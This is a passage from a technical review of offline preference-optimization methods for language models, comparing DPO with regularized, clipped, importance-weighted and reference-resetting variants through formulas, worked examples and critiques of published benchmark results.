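| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the standard setting, one pass at β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO has a very large advantage when training runs too long or β is too small. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because both methods used the same two values of β and χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. At equal β, its policies did stay closer to the reference. The comparison omits DPO with a β above 0.05, which is the obvious baseline for the longer runs. The results make a good case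 that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β, but they don't establish that its best policy is better than DPO's best.

They also seem inconsistent with the LSC-DPO results. A β of 0.005 ruined DPO on this small summarization model in a single pass, yet Llama3-8B did best at 0.01, the lowest value tested. The two studies differ in model, data and learning rate, so neither supports a general recommendation about β.

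### Estimating KL on the policy's own responses

HyPO, the hybrid method of Song and colleagues, penalizes the unseen response directly. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty that it estimates from new responses:

L_DPO + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the added penalty. The current policy writes responses to prompts, and the trainer computes the log-ratio of each. Averaging log-ratio × ∇ log π(y|x) over these responses estimates the gradient of the KL term, so a step against it lowers the probability of responses that have become unusually likely. In the three-response example, the bad policy would produce the unseen response in 92 percent of samples, each with a log-ratio of 1.53. The KL term would then be 1.23, against 0.10 for the good policy, and the combined loss would favor the good one by 1.13 λ.

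HyPO has to generate text during training and run the reference model on it, so it is not purely offline. Song and colleagues report that on TL;DR summaries it had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower KL divergence from the reference. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, and it reduced the overfitting seen in offline training.

This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than most comparisons of online and offline training. The new responses aren't labeled for quality, so HyPO can't have gained by learning more about preferences. Some of the difference could still come from how β was tuned. If a DPO run is past the peak of its overoptimization curve, a larger β would raise its win rate and lower its divergence, so the strongest test would compare HyPO with DPO's whole curve of win rate against divergence.

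HyPO applies a weak divergence to the policy's own responses, while χPO applies a stronger one to the dataset's responses. Huang and colleagues also analyze a method that avoids both weaknesses. It trains a separate reward model, then uses PPO or a similar algorithm to maximize the average of r − βz over the policy's own responses. Its guarantee doesn't depend on V, but it loses the simplicity that made offline training attractive.

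### Likelihood terms and limits on displaced probability

Several methods stay offline and instead keep the dataset's responses from losing too much probability. DPO-Positive (Pal et al.) subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response is less likely than under the reference. *Your SFT Loss Is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer* (Liu et al., 2024) adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO, and two other groups proposed similar methods. *C2-DPO* penalizes changes in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, measured in either of two ways. All of these terms distinguish between the two example policies.

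| Quantity penalized | Policy (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | Policy (0.06, 0.02, 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive: fall in the preferred response's log-probability | 0 | 1.90 |
| Fine-tuning loss on reference responses: KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0.12 | 1.65 |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic form: squared sum of the two log-ratios | 0.08 | 23.9 |
| C2-DPO, plain form: change in the pair's total probability | 0 | −0.72 |

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the policy gives the preferred response less probability than the reference does. The policy (0.40, 0.02, 0.58) incurs no penalty, although most of the probability taken from the rejected response has gone to the unseen one. In a real language model, the reference probability of any one response is far lower. A reference might give a particular 100-token answer a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and keeping it there leaves almost all of the remaining probability unconstrained.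 Any wider benefit must come from how the network generalizes from that answer to similar ones.

The fine-tuning term covers more responses when they are sampled from the reference policy. Maximizing their likelihood is then the same as minimizing KL(π_ref ‖ π), which needs only samples from the reference. But this direction of the divergence mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference often gives. When a response's probability rises from one in a thousand to one half, as in the earlier example, the divergence is only 0.69. Existing guarantees for the combined loss also require the set of possible policies to be convex, meaning that any probabilistic mixture of two policies is also in the set. The set of language models with a fixed architecture isn't convex. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the combined loss can fail in much the same way as DPO, again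 using an example with rare responses. Their result is for the worst case, and a fine-tuning term did help in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments.

C2-DPO bases its constraints on an unusual derivation of DPO, which applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset and still arrives at the ordinary DPO loss. But a sum of log-ratios over only a few responses can be negative, so the objective can reward a policy for making all of them less likely. At the optimum, any dataset response whose reward is no higher than that of the best response outside the dataset has at most 1/e of its reference probability, a fall of at least 63 percent. When the dataset has two responses per prompt, nearly every response in it meets that condition. The usual derivation of DPO, from the full KL penalty, gives the same loss without this result, so the proof shows that the loss permits such a fall but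 not that training must cause it.

The logarithmic form of C2-DPO adds

λ (log-ratio of y_w + log-ratio of y_l)²

to the loss. This needs no extra model runs, because DPO already computes both log-ratios. In the experiments λ was only 0.0002, but log-ratios of long responses are large. If they fell to −100 and −150, the penalty would be 12.5, against a starting DPO loss of 0.69. The plain form keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant, so the preferred response can gain only what the rejected one loses. This is the tightest of these limits on displaced probability, and it also stops the policy from shifting probability toward good answers outside the dataset.

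*C2-DPO* appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. An early version, which calls the method C-3DPO, compares the two forms on 200 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and ten random seeds. The logarithmic form did better against DPO. It also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model, while on TL;DR summaries the improvement appeared at higher sampling temperatures. According to the paper, the best models usually make some unseen answers more likely, which may explain why the stricter form did worse. Wins over DPO at a single β wouldn't show that the new constraint was necessary, because the method has one more setting than DPO, λ, and a larger β by itself reduced KL in the paper's measurement.

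### A minimum preference for the better response

The final method adds a constraint to the RLHF objective, though not one that keeps the policy near the reference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two procedures match only if the best RLHF policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. At the RLHF optimum,

log π*(y_w|x) − log π*(y_l|x) = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) + (r_w − r_l)/β.

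If the reference strongly favors the rejected response, the right-hand side can be negative even though the preferred response has the higher reward. Yang and colleagues found this in 45.5 percent of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't make the two optima differ. If every pair had many independent labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss would be lowest at exactly the difference the formula gives, even when that is negative. The optima differ when each pair has a single label, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, even with a good reference. The figure of 45.5 percent is also hard to interpret. The average reward term in the formula was 0.20, which at β = 0.1 implies an average reward difference of 0.02. With that difference, judges who followed Bradley–Terry would pick the better response only 50.5 percent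 of the time. The formula also compares total log-probabilities, which fall with length, so a good answer can count as a violation just because it is longer.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. After an approximation, the loss becomes

L_CPO = −log σ( β × margin − γ [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

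The subtracted term raises the margin that the policy must reach before the gradient fades. With a large enough γ, the optimal policy always prefers the recorded winner. The loss doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the reference, and because it depends only on the margin, it is the same for the two example policies. With whole-response probabilities, the subtracted term would be extremely large, so the γ of 0.25 in the experiments makes sense only if the probabilities are normalized in some way.

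Yang and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.6 percent for CPO and 25.1 for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6 and DPO 28.9. The gap on AlpacaEval 2 was much wider when they first damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. CPO scored 27.6 and DPO 17.2 when they used 20 percent of the dataset for this, and 24.3 and 16.0 when they used 40 percent. These runs support the narrower claim that DPO has trouble correcting a reference that prefers bad answers, a case where staying close to the reference is the wrong goal.

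CPO's tuning weakens the comparison on undamaged models. Yang and colleagues tested seven values of γ on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and the one they used throughout, 0.25, scored best. Under a newer judge than the one in the main comparison, the length-corrected score was 34.0 at 0.25 but 26.3 at 0.15, so CPO was quite sensitive to a setting that DPO doesn't have. Lowering β also keeps the DPO gradient from fading, and it more than doubled DPO's score in Qu and colleagues' experiments, so CPO should be compared with DPO using an equally well-tuned β.

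## Clipping ratios and weights in offline losses

PPO's clip removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio past a cap. It needs no second-order calculation or divergence estimate, so it is an obvious candidate for an offline loss. Offline methods cap several other quantities, with quite different effects.

| Quantity capped | Effect beyond the cap |
|---|---|
| Ratio of policy to reference probability | That response or token contributes no gradient |
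| Margin between two responses | The whole pair contributes no gradient |
| Importance weight that multiplies the loss | The pair keeps a gradient of limited size |
| Log-probability under the reference | The point from which the loss measures movement shifts |
| Length of the gradient vector | The optimizer takes a smaller step in the same direction |

Capping the gradient's norm is standard practice in training neural networks. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) distinguishes it from PPO's clip, which acts on a ratio inside the loss. The gradient cap limits the size of each optimizer step but not the number of steps, so a DPO run can still move any distance from the reference policy.

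### The sigmoid and the hinge

The DPO loss already contains a soft limit on the margin, because its gradient has weight β σ(−β × margin) and fades as the margin widens. SLiC has a hard limit. In the form that researchers usually compare with DPO, its loss for a pair is

max(0, 1 − β × margin).

SLiC uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the margin grows and stays at zero once it reaches it. With β = 0.1, its gradient is constant up to a margin of 10 and zero beyond that. The DPO gradient shrinks gradually, with 54 percent of its initial weight left at a margin of 10 and 2 percent at 46.

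PPO's clip is a hinge too. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, start from the fact that maximizing PPO's clipped term gives the same gradient as minimizing

|A| × max(0, ε − sign(A) × (ρ − 1)).

This reaches zero exactly where PPO's term goes flat.

PPO applies its hinge to each token, whereas SLiC applies one hinge to the difference between two responses' log-probabilities. If training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred response by 90 and that of the rejected response by 100, the margin is 10 and SLiC's gradient is zero. A separate hinge for each response would still raise the preferred response's probability. The clip in chi-squared preference optimization has the same limitation because it also acts on a difference between responses.

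*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* proves that a variant of PPO-Clip converges to the best policy, and that the width of the clipping range changes the speed of convergence only by a constant factor. The range doesn't determine where training ends, because each round measures ratios from the latest policy. The simplest version of the proof also requires every action to appear in the data infinitely often in every state. Offline DPO measures ratios from a fixed reference and trains on a finite dataset, so it meets neither condition.

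### Copying PPO's clip into DPO

A literal copy would keep DPO's sigmoid and cap the ratios inside it. With ρ_w and ρ_l for the policy-to-reference ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss becomes

−log σ( β [ log min(ρ_w, 1 + ε) − log max(ρ_l, 1 − ε) ] ).

As in PPO, the caps are one-sided, so a preferred response that has lost probability still gets an upward push. With ε = 0.2, the expression in square brackets can't exceed

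ln(1.2/0.8) ≈ 0.405.

At β = 0.1, that gives a preference probability of σ(0.0405) = 0.51, and the loss can fall only from 0.693 to 0.673. A 99 percent probability would require a margin of 46 at this β. If the two responses contributed equally to that margin, each ratio would have to change by a factor of about ten billion. A larger β would raise the predicted probability, but the loss would still give no incentive to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by more than 50 percent.

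Clipping the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself makes little difference. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes this variant for image generators, keeping the log-ratio between −ε and ε. At ε = 0.2, the largest margin would be 0.4.

Clipping token by token has the opposite problem, because the limit is too loose. With PPO's usual ε of 0.2 and 200 tokens in each response, the preferred response can become 1.2²⁰⁰ (about 7 × 10¹⁵) times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one can fall to 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of its reference probability, before every token reaches its limit. The margin is then 81, where the DPO gradient has almost vanished anyway. The largest possible margin also depends on length, and is only 8 for two 20-token responses. For 200 tokens, ε would have to be about 0.001 to hold the margin to 0.4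 and about 0.11 to allow a margin of 46, so there is no particular reason to use 0.2 here.

The bigger difference is that PPO's anchor moves, so in the earlier example a response's probability could rise from 0.10 to 0.62 over ten rounds. If the reference never moves, the cap stays at 0.12 however many times the run passes through the data. The clip then limits the total change rather than the size of each step, much like the target margin in IPO, which would also be 0.405 at β = 1.23. One large step can still overshoot the limit, as in PPO.

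A total budget could still be useful. In the three-response example, DPO assigns the same loss to a good policy, (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and a bad one, (0.06, 0.02, 0.92). The clipped margin is 0.405 for the good policy and ln(0.15/0.8) = −1.67 for the bad one, so the clipped loss is lower for the good policy. But clipping doesn't directly limit the probability of the unseen response. The policy (0.48, 0.02, 0.50) has the same clipped loss as the good one, even though it gives the unseen response a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.20.

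### Capping an importance weight

Nguyen and colleagues leave the ratios inside the sigmoid alone and put a new factor outside it. Their method, importance-sampled direct alignment (IS-DAAs, June 2025), multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The method is called IS-DPO when used with the DPO loss. If the reference policy generated both responses, w is the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In expectation, the weighted average over the fixed data then equals the average that online DPO would take over responses sampled from the current policy. The weighting also restores the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the squared-margin part of the loss. In the paper's four-response example, the weighted term's gradient stayed closely aligned with the KL gradient at every β from 0.05 to 1,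 while the unweighted term's gradient did not.

The derivation places w outside the gradient. Otherwise a policy could lower its loss simply by making both responses unlikely.

Because w is the product of the ratios of every token in both responses, a few pairs could dominate a batch. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap w at ε, although their printed formula has a maximum where a cap requires a minimum. The best setting in their tests was log ε = 1, a cap of about 2.7. The cap makes training more stable but adds bias. If both responses in a pair have become three times as likely, the pair should have a weight of 9 but gets only about 2.7, so the loss underweights pairs that the current policy would often produce. A pair above the cap still gets about 2.7 times its ordinary DPO gradient, unlike a token beyond PPO's cap, which gets no gradient.

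The weight can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and much of the restraint on the policy comes from small weights. In the three-response example, w is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the good policy and 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075 for the bad one. When DPO lowers the probabilities of both responses, the weight drops toward zero and the pair nearly stops affecting the policy. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratios fell during training, and they compare the effect to early stopping. Small weights prevent further drift on those pairs but don't restore the lost probability.

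The summarization experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B for two passes over TL;DR pairs, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the outputs. At β = 0.01, DPO and its regularized variants, except chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), did best after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. IS-DPO improved or held steady throughout, and its KL divergence settled at about 30, well below that of the other methods. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods but still had a higher win rate, so the weight does more than strengthen the penalty. Raising the cap to log ε = 1 increased the divergence and the win rate, which reached about 92 percent.

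Further experiments used dialogue data and general instructions, with β = 0.05 for every method. The first three columns are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model as judge | Dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning loss | 81.5 | 66.5 | 5.8 | 5.29 |
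| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9 | 58.0 | 3.7 | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beats DPO on dialogue by about three points with either judge. The GPT-4 comparison used 256 prompts, so a single run has a standard error of almost three points, though the averages cover three runs. The differences from DPO on the other two benchmarks are too small to mean much.

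The theory also doesn't fit these data perfectly. The denominators in w should be the probabilities under the policy that wrote the responses, but UltraFeedback, the source of the general instructions, contains responses from many other models, so dividing by π_ref no longer reproduces the online average. On summaries at β = 0.01, part of IS-DPO's final lead comes from training DPO past its peak. Stopping DPO earlier is an alternative that takes less compute.

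### Clipping the reference instead of the policy

Le, Tran and colleagues, in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, measure movement from several models at once. With weights α_k that sum to 1, their combined reference is

π̃_ref(y|x) = 1 / Σ_k [α_k / π_k(y|x)].

This harmonic mean stays close to the smallest of the probabilities. If two equally weighted models assign probabilities of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹³⁰ to a response, the harmonic mean is 2 × 10⁻¹³⁰. Models from different families can differ by that much on the same response, and the loss may then diverge.

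To prevent this, Le and colleagues keep the log-probability that each additional model assigns to a response within a fraction ε of its value under the starting model. They call this clipped trust-region optimization. For a response with a log-probability of −200 and ε = 0.05, the permitted range is −210 to −190, so the probabilities can still differ by a factor of up to about 22,000 in either direction. The method divides a total of ε_max between the two responses in a pair and gives the less likely one the larger share.

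All the reference models are frozen, so this clip doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved and, despite its name, doesn't limit any update. It still had a large effect on training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a Llama 2 chat model on a small dataset in telling preferred from rejected responses, averaged over five runs.

| ε_max | Second reference: another Llama | Second reference: a Mistral model |
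|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 54 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 61 |
| 1 | 53 | 49 |
| No clip | 51 | 45 |

Adding the Mistral model without the clip did more harm than good. However, the accuracy figures may overstate the benefit at 0.1, because the method scores a response by its log-ratio to the combined reference, so the second model's probabilities affect the score directly as well as through training. GPT-4o also preferred the method's written answers to DPO's on 45 percent of 300 dialogue prompts and preferred DPO's on 31 percent, but this test didn't vary the clip.

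### Precedents in offline reinforcement learning

In *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization*, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2023) adapt PPO's clipped objective to fixed data in simulated robotics. They first train a policy to imitate the logged actions and then improve it with the clipped objective. For each update, they take situations from the log, let the current policy choose the actions, and estimate the advantages of those actions with value functions learned from the logged rewards. Whenever an update improves the policy, the new policy becomes the anchor. They also shrink the clipping range by 4 percent per step for the first 200 steps, to stop many small steps from adding up to a large one.

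This work directly compares fixed and moving anchors. Keeping the imitated policy as the anchor improved on plain imitation, but moving the anchor worked better, even after the researchers tuned each version separately. How fast the range shrank also mattered, since some runs collapsed when it stayed constant or shrank by 10 percent per step. Its initial width made little difference on most tasks.

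Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imitate only logged actions and give each one the weight

[π(a|s) / π_data(a|s)] × exp(A/λ),

where a is the action, s is the situation, π_data is an estimate of the policy that produced the log, and a larger λ makes the step more cautious. The ratio makes each step start from the current policy rather than from π_data. Small steps can therefore lead far from π_data, while the policy keeps imitating actions from the log. Nguyen and colleagues give the same argument for IS-DPO. Mao and colleagues control the variance by normalizing the ratios within each batch, not by capping them, and found that omitting this made results only slightly worse. They also prove a limit on how much any step can lower the expected reward. The proof assumes that no policy during training takes any action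 in any situation more than C times as often as the log does.

Preference data lack much of the information these methods need. A robotics log records a reward after every action, which makes it possible to train a value function to estimate each action's advantage. A preference pair records only which of two complete responses was preferred, so it provides no advantage for individual tokens and no score for a third response. Zhuang and colleagues' method also needs some estimate of true performance to decide whether to move the anchor. A reward model could fill these gaps, but sampling from the current policy, scoring the samples and clipping the update would then be very close to PPO.

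Restricting a policy to logged behavior is also less meaningful for text than for robotics. A robot's log can contain many actions from similar situations, while a preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt. A language model also gives every response some probability, so a rule that permits only responses the sampling policy could have produced does not exclude any.

### Does DPO need a ratio clip?

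In *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DPO and a related loss to train Llama models to suggest rare diseases from clinical descriptions. They argue that ratio clipping is usually unnecessary in this setting because the reference policy and β already control how far a DPO policy moves, and because the loss is supervised and involves no repeated sampling. They saw no instability with ordinary precautions such as low learning rates, but they report no run with a ratio clip for comparison.

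PPO uses clipping to protect an estimate that reweights old samples. Ordinary DPO doesn't reweight its samples, so it has no such estimate to protect unless a method such as IS-DPO adds one. But stable training doesn't show that β and the reference model are enough to constrain the policy, because probability can still move to responses outside the training data.

No one appears to have published a direct test of adding a PPO-style ratio clip to offline DPO on a language model, with the reference fixed and nothing else changed.

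The closest experiments, in *SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), are on diffusion models, which generate an image or video by removing noise in many steps. One of the paper's methods multiplies the DPO loss at each noise level by an importance weight clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and masks noise levels where the weight is low. A video model with 2 billion parameters scored 80.9 on a quality benchmark before training. After 500 training steps, it scored 81.4 with this method and 81.2 with ordinary DPO. After 1,000 steps, it scored 81.5 with this method and 67.3 with ordinary DPO.

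The method prevented a collapse but barely raised the best score. Clipping may not be what prevented the collapse, because simply leaving out the noise levels with low weights also made training more stable in a separate experiment. Importance weighting was also of limited help with unsuitable data. When the training images came from stronger generators and the model could hardly reproduce them, ordinary DPO made the model worse, and weighting only kept it at about its original level.

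*PrefPI* (2026) repeatedly applies DPO to fresh samples from a diffusion model. Training became more stable after a change to the loss limited how much training could worsen the model's fit to rejected samples. The same runs also used gradient clipping and averaged weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the limit.

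## Resetting the reference while the data stay fixed

PPO measures each step from the latest policy, whereas DPO measures all movement from one fixed reference. Reference resets let the reference change during offline training too. At intervals, the trainer replaces the reference with the current policy, or with an average of the two, and then continues training on the same dataset. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al.) adds resets to three losses to produce TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO, where TR stands for "trust region". KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) is related to DPO but learns from single responses labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

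### Soft and hard updates

A soft update follows every training step and averages the weights of the two networks:

new π_ref weights = α × (π weights) + (1 − α) × (old π_ref weights).

Averaging weights is reasonable here because both networks start from the same model. A hard update copies the policy into the reference once every τ steps. Setting α to 0, or τ to more steps than the run contains, recovers the original method. Because the reference changes during training, the trainer can't compute its log-probabilities in advance and has to keep it in memory. This lengthened DPO runs by only 3 to 4 percent.

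The argument for resets is based on the curvature of the loss. With Δ = β × margin, the DPO loss has a slope of −σ(−Δ) and a curvature of σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). The curvature falls from 0.25 at Δ = 0 to 0.007 at Δ = 5, so the loss flattens as training proceeds. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that if both responses in a pair lose probability early in a run, the flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse. A reset returns the margin to zero, which restores the slope and curvature.

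Resets clearly keep the gradient from fading, but it is less clear why this should reverse the decline. The restored gradient is the same one that widened the margin, and in a shared network it often lowers the probability of both responses, so restoring it could just as easily prolong the decline.

The curvature argument also fits IPO poorly, because a squared error has the same curvature at every margin. IPO's loss is minimized at a margin of 1/(2β) over the reference, so each reset moves the target to 1/(2β) beyond the margin the policy has already gained. At β = 0.01, that is 50 more each time, so repeated resets remove the finite target that limited IPO.

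### Repeated resets and a smaller β

Suppose that training finds the exact optimum between resets and that people's preferences don't change. The first round then gives

π₁(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant for each prompt". The next round treats π₁ as the reference and multiplies by the same exponential again, so

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(2r(x,y)/β).

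After k rounds the exponent is k r(x,y)/β, so one round with β/k in place of β gives the same policy. In the earlier example with responses A and B and β = 0.5, A's probability is 0.88 after the first round and 0.98 after the second. A single round at β = 0.25 also gives 0.98. IPO behaves the same way, since k targets of 1/(2β) add up to k/(2β), which is the target for one round with β/k.

The sequence is a form of mirror descent, a standard optimization method, and converges to a policy that gives the best response all the probability. With a fixed reference, training k times as long would not change an exactly optimized policy after the first round. So if resets do better than a smaller β, the reason must be something this calculation omits, either the finite dataset or the path the optimizer takes through it.

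### How far behind the reference stays

The formula for the soft update shows how quickly the reference follows the policy. Suppose every step moves the policy's weights by the same amount, and measure the gap between the two networks in steps. A step widens the gap from g to g + 1, and the update then shrinks it to (1 − α)(g + 1). The gap settles where the two balance, at

g = (1 − α)/α.

The reference is two-thirds of a step behind at α = 0.6, one of the settings used most in the paper, and a quarter of a step behind at α = 0.8.

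A gap this small barely changes the DPO loss. If the margin over a fixed reference grew by 1 per step, then at β = 0.05 the factor σ(−β × margin) would fall from 0.5 to 0.007 within 100 steps. With a soft update at α = 0.6, it would stay at 0.49 for the whole run. The loss would keep pushing the two responses in every pair apart with nearly the same strength, even in pairs that the policy already ordered correctly. The reference would then have almost no effect on the loss, and only the learning rate and the number of steps would limit how far the policy moves.

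"Trust region" is therefore a loose name for the method. Unlike TRPO, TR-DPO doesn't limit the divergence of each update. Its anchor also moves away from the data, because the dataset still contains responses from the models that originally generated them. PPO samples new responses whenever its anchor moves, so its data keep matching the anchor. Gorbatovski and colleagues say only that their process resembles trust-region optimization, and they describe resets as relaxing the constraint that keeps the policy near the SFT model. They claim that the policy can move further from that model before its quality declines.

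### Experiments with a toy model and Pythia

Their first test reused the small recurrent network in which Rafailov and colleagues had shown probability moving to sequences outside the data. Over 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO again raised the probability of sequences outside the single training pair. With resets (α = 0.6 or τ = 8), that probability fell and the probability of the preferred sequence rose. KTO didn't move probability outside the pair even without resets. This shows that the path can matter in a very small network, but the published curves don't include DPO at a lower β, a control that is needed because of the β/k calculation.

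The larger experiments used Pythia models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on Reddit TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared the output of each TR method with that of its original version on 500 prompts. The table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points.

| Method and model size | Dialogue, α = 0.6 | Dialogue, τ = 512 | Summaries, α = 0.6 | Summaries, τ = 512 |
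|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO, 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| TR-DPO, 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| TR-DPO, 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| TR-IPO, 2.8B | +8.8 | +13.2 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| TR-IPO, 6.9B | +1.2 | +2.2 | −9.0 | +14.3 |
| TR-IPO, 12B | −1.6 | −0.4 | −9.0 | +9.2 |
| TR-KTO, 2.8B | +3.0 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +6.4 |
| TR-KTO, 6.9B | −0.4 | −2.0 | +6.8 | +15.0 |
| TR-KTO, 12B | +3.4 | +8.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 |

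Hard updates did better in 15 of 18 comparisons and soft updates in 10 of 18. Each difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so most could individually be noise. At 6.9 billion parameters, TR-DPO with soft updates won 35.0 percent of the dialogue comparisons and lost 40.6 percent. The researchers chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 after trying about a dozen settings on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. On summaries, both kinds of update passed a significance test only narrowly, at p = 0.049, and the test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

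In the hard-update experiments on summaries, one pass over the 73,396 TL;DR pairs in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps, so with τ = 512 the reference changes only once, 61 steps before the end. By the time of the reset, the learning rate has fallen to about 13 percent of its peak. Until then, TR-DPO and DPO are the same algorithm. The paper's introduction highlights gains of 8.4 points for DPO and 14.3 for IPO from this setting. The late reset may have some effect, because it suddenly restores the gradient on every pair, but it can't have kept the policy from drifting during the first nine-tenths of the run.

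More frequent resets made the summaries worse. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO trailed DPO by 2.4 points at τ = 256, by 13.0 at τ = 128 and by 29.2 at τ = 64. On dialogue, where a run has about 1,256 steps, TR-DPO also lost heavily to DPO at τ = 64 but beat it at 256, 512 and 1,024. These results don't suggest that Pythia models benefit from a reference that closely follows the policy.

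### Experiments with Llama 3

The strongest results come from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In the base setting, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat, a set of general conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback preferences. In the instruct setting, they started from Meta's own chat model and had it generate the responses, and a ranking model picked the best and worst of each set of eight. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates. MixEval combines many knowledge and reasoning tests.

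| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Base: MixEval | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 3.2 | 64.8 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 71.2 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, α = 0.8 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, τ = 32 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 71.3 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 70.9 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, α = 0.8 | 29.5 | 19.4 | 70.8 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
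| TR-IPO, τ = 32 | 28.1 | 21.1 | 71.3 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 71.4 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| TR-KTO, α = 0.8 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 71.5 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, τ = 32 | 16.5 | 14.3 | 71.6 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

TR-DPO gained more than nine points on AlpacaEval 2, far more than the benchmark's standard error of 0.8. On Arena-Hard, it gained about five points in the base setting and little or nothing in the instruct setting. The methods barely differed on MixEval, so the gains were confined to tests in which GPT-4 judges the style and usefulness of an answer.

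DPO and IPO scored differently without resets but almost the same with them. One would expect this if resets stop both losses from saturating, because the losses differ mainly in how their gradients fade as the margin grows. If neither gradient fades, both losses push the two responses apart.

The comparison was uneven because Gorbatovski and colleagues ran only the TR versions themselves and took the scores for DPO, IPO and KTO from the paper that introduced SimPO, whose setup they followed. They also tried eight values of α and five of τ on AlpacaEval 2, and for DPO and IPO the settings in the table are the ones that scored best there. These differ from the Pythia settings. On Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 scores for TR-DPO rose as resets became more frequent, from 20.3 at τ = 256 to 27.7 at τ = 32, or 14 resets in a run of about 478 steps. At τ = 16 the score fell to 26.4, and still smaller values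 made training unstable, as did α = 0.9. On Pythia, the worst setting tested was τ = 64, which is close to the best one for Llama 3.

The sweep doesn't match the lag formula either. At α = 0.1 the reference should be nine steps behind, close to the average gap of 7.5 steps at τ = 16. Yet α = 0.1 scored 17.2, below plain DPO, while τ = 16 scored 26.4. At α = 0.6, β should also hardly matter, because it mostly rescales the whole gradient and the optimizer cancels most of that rescaling. In the Pythia experiments, however, β still affected how far TR-DPO moved, and with α = 0.6 and β = 0.01 the model began repeating words. Either the soft updates in the experiments followed the policy more slowly than the printed formula implies, or the average gap doesn't capture some difference in how the two kinds of update work.

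### Quality at equal divergence

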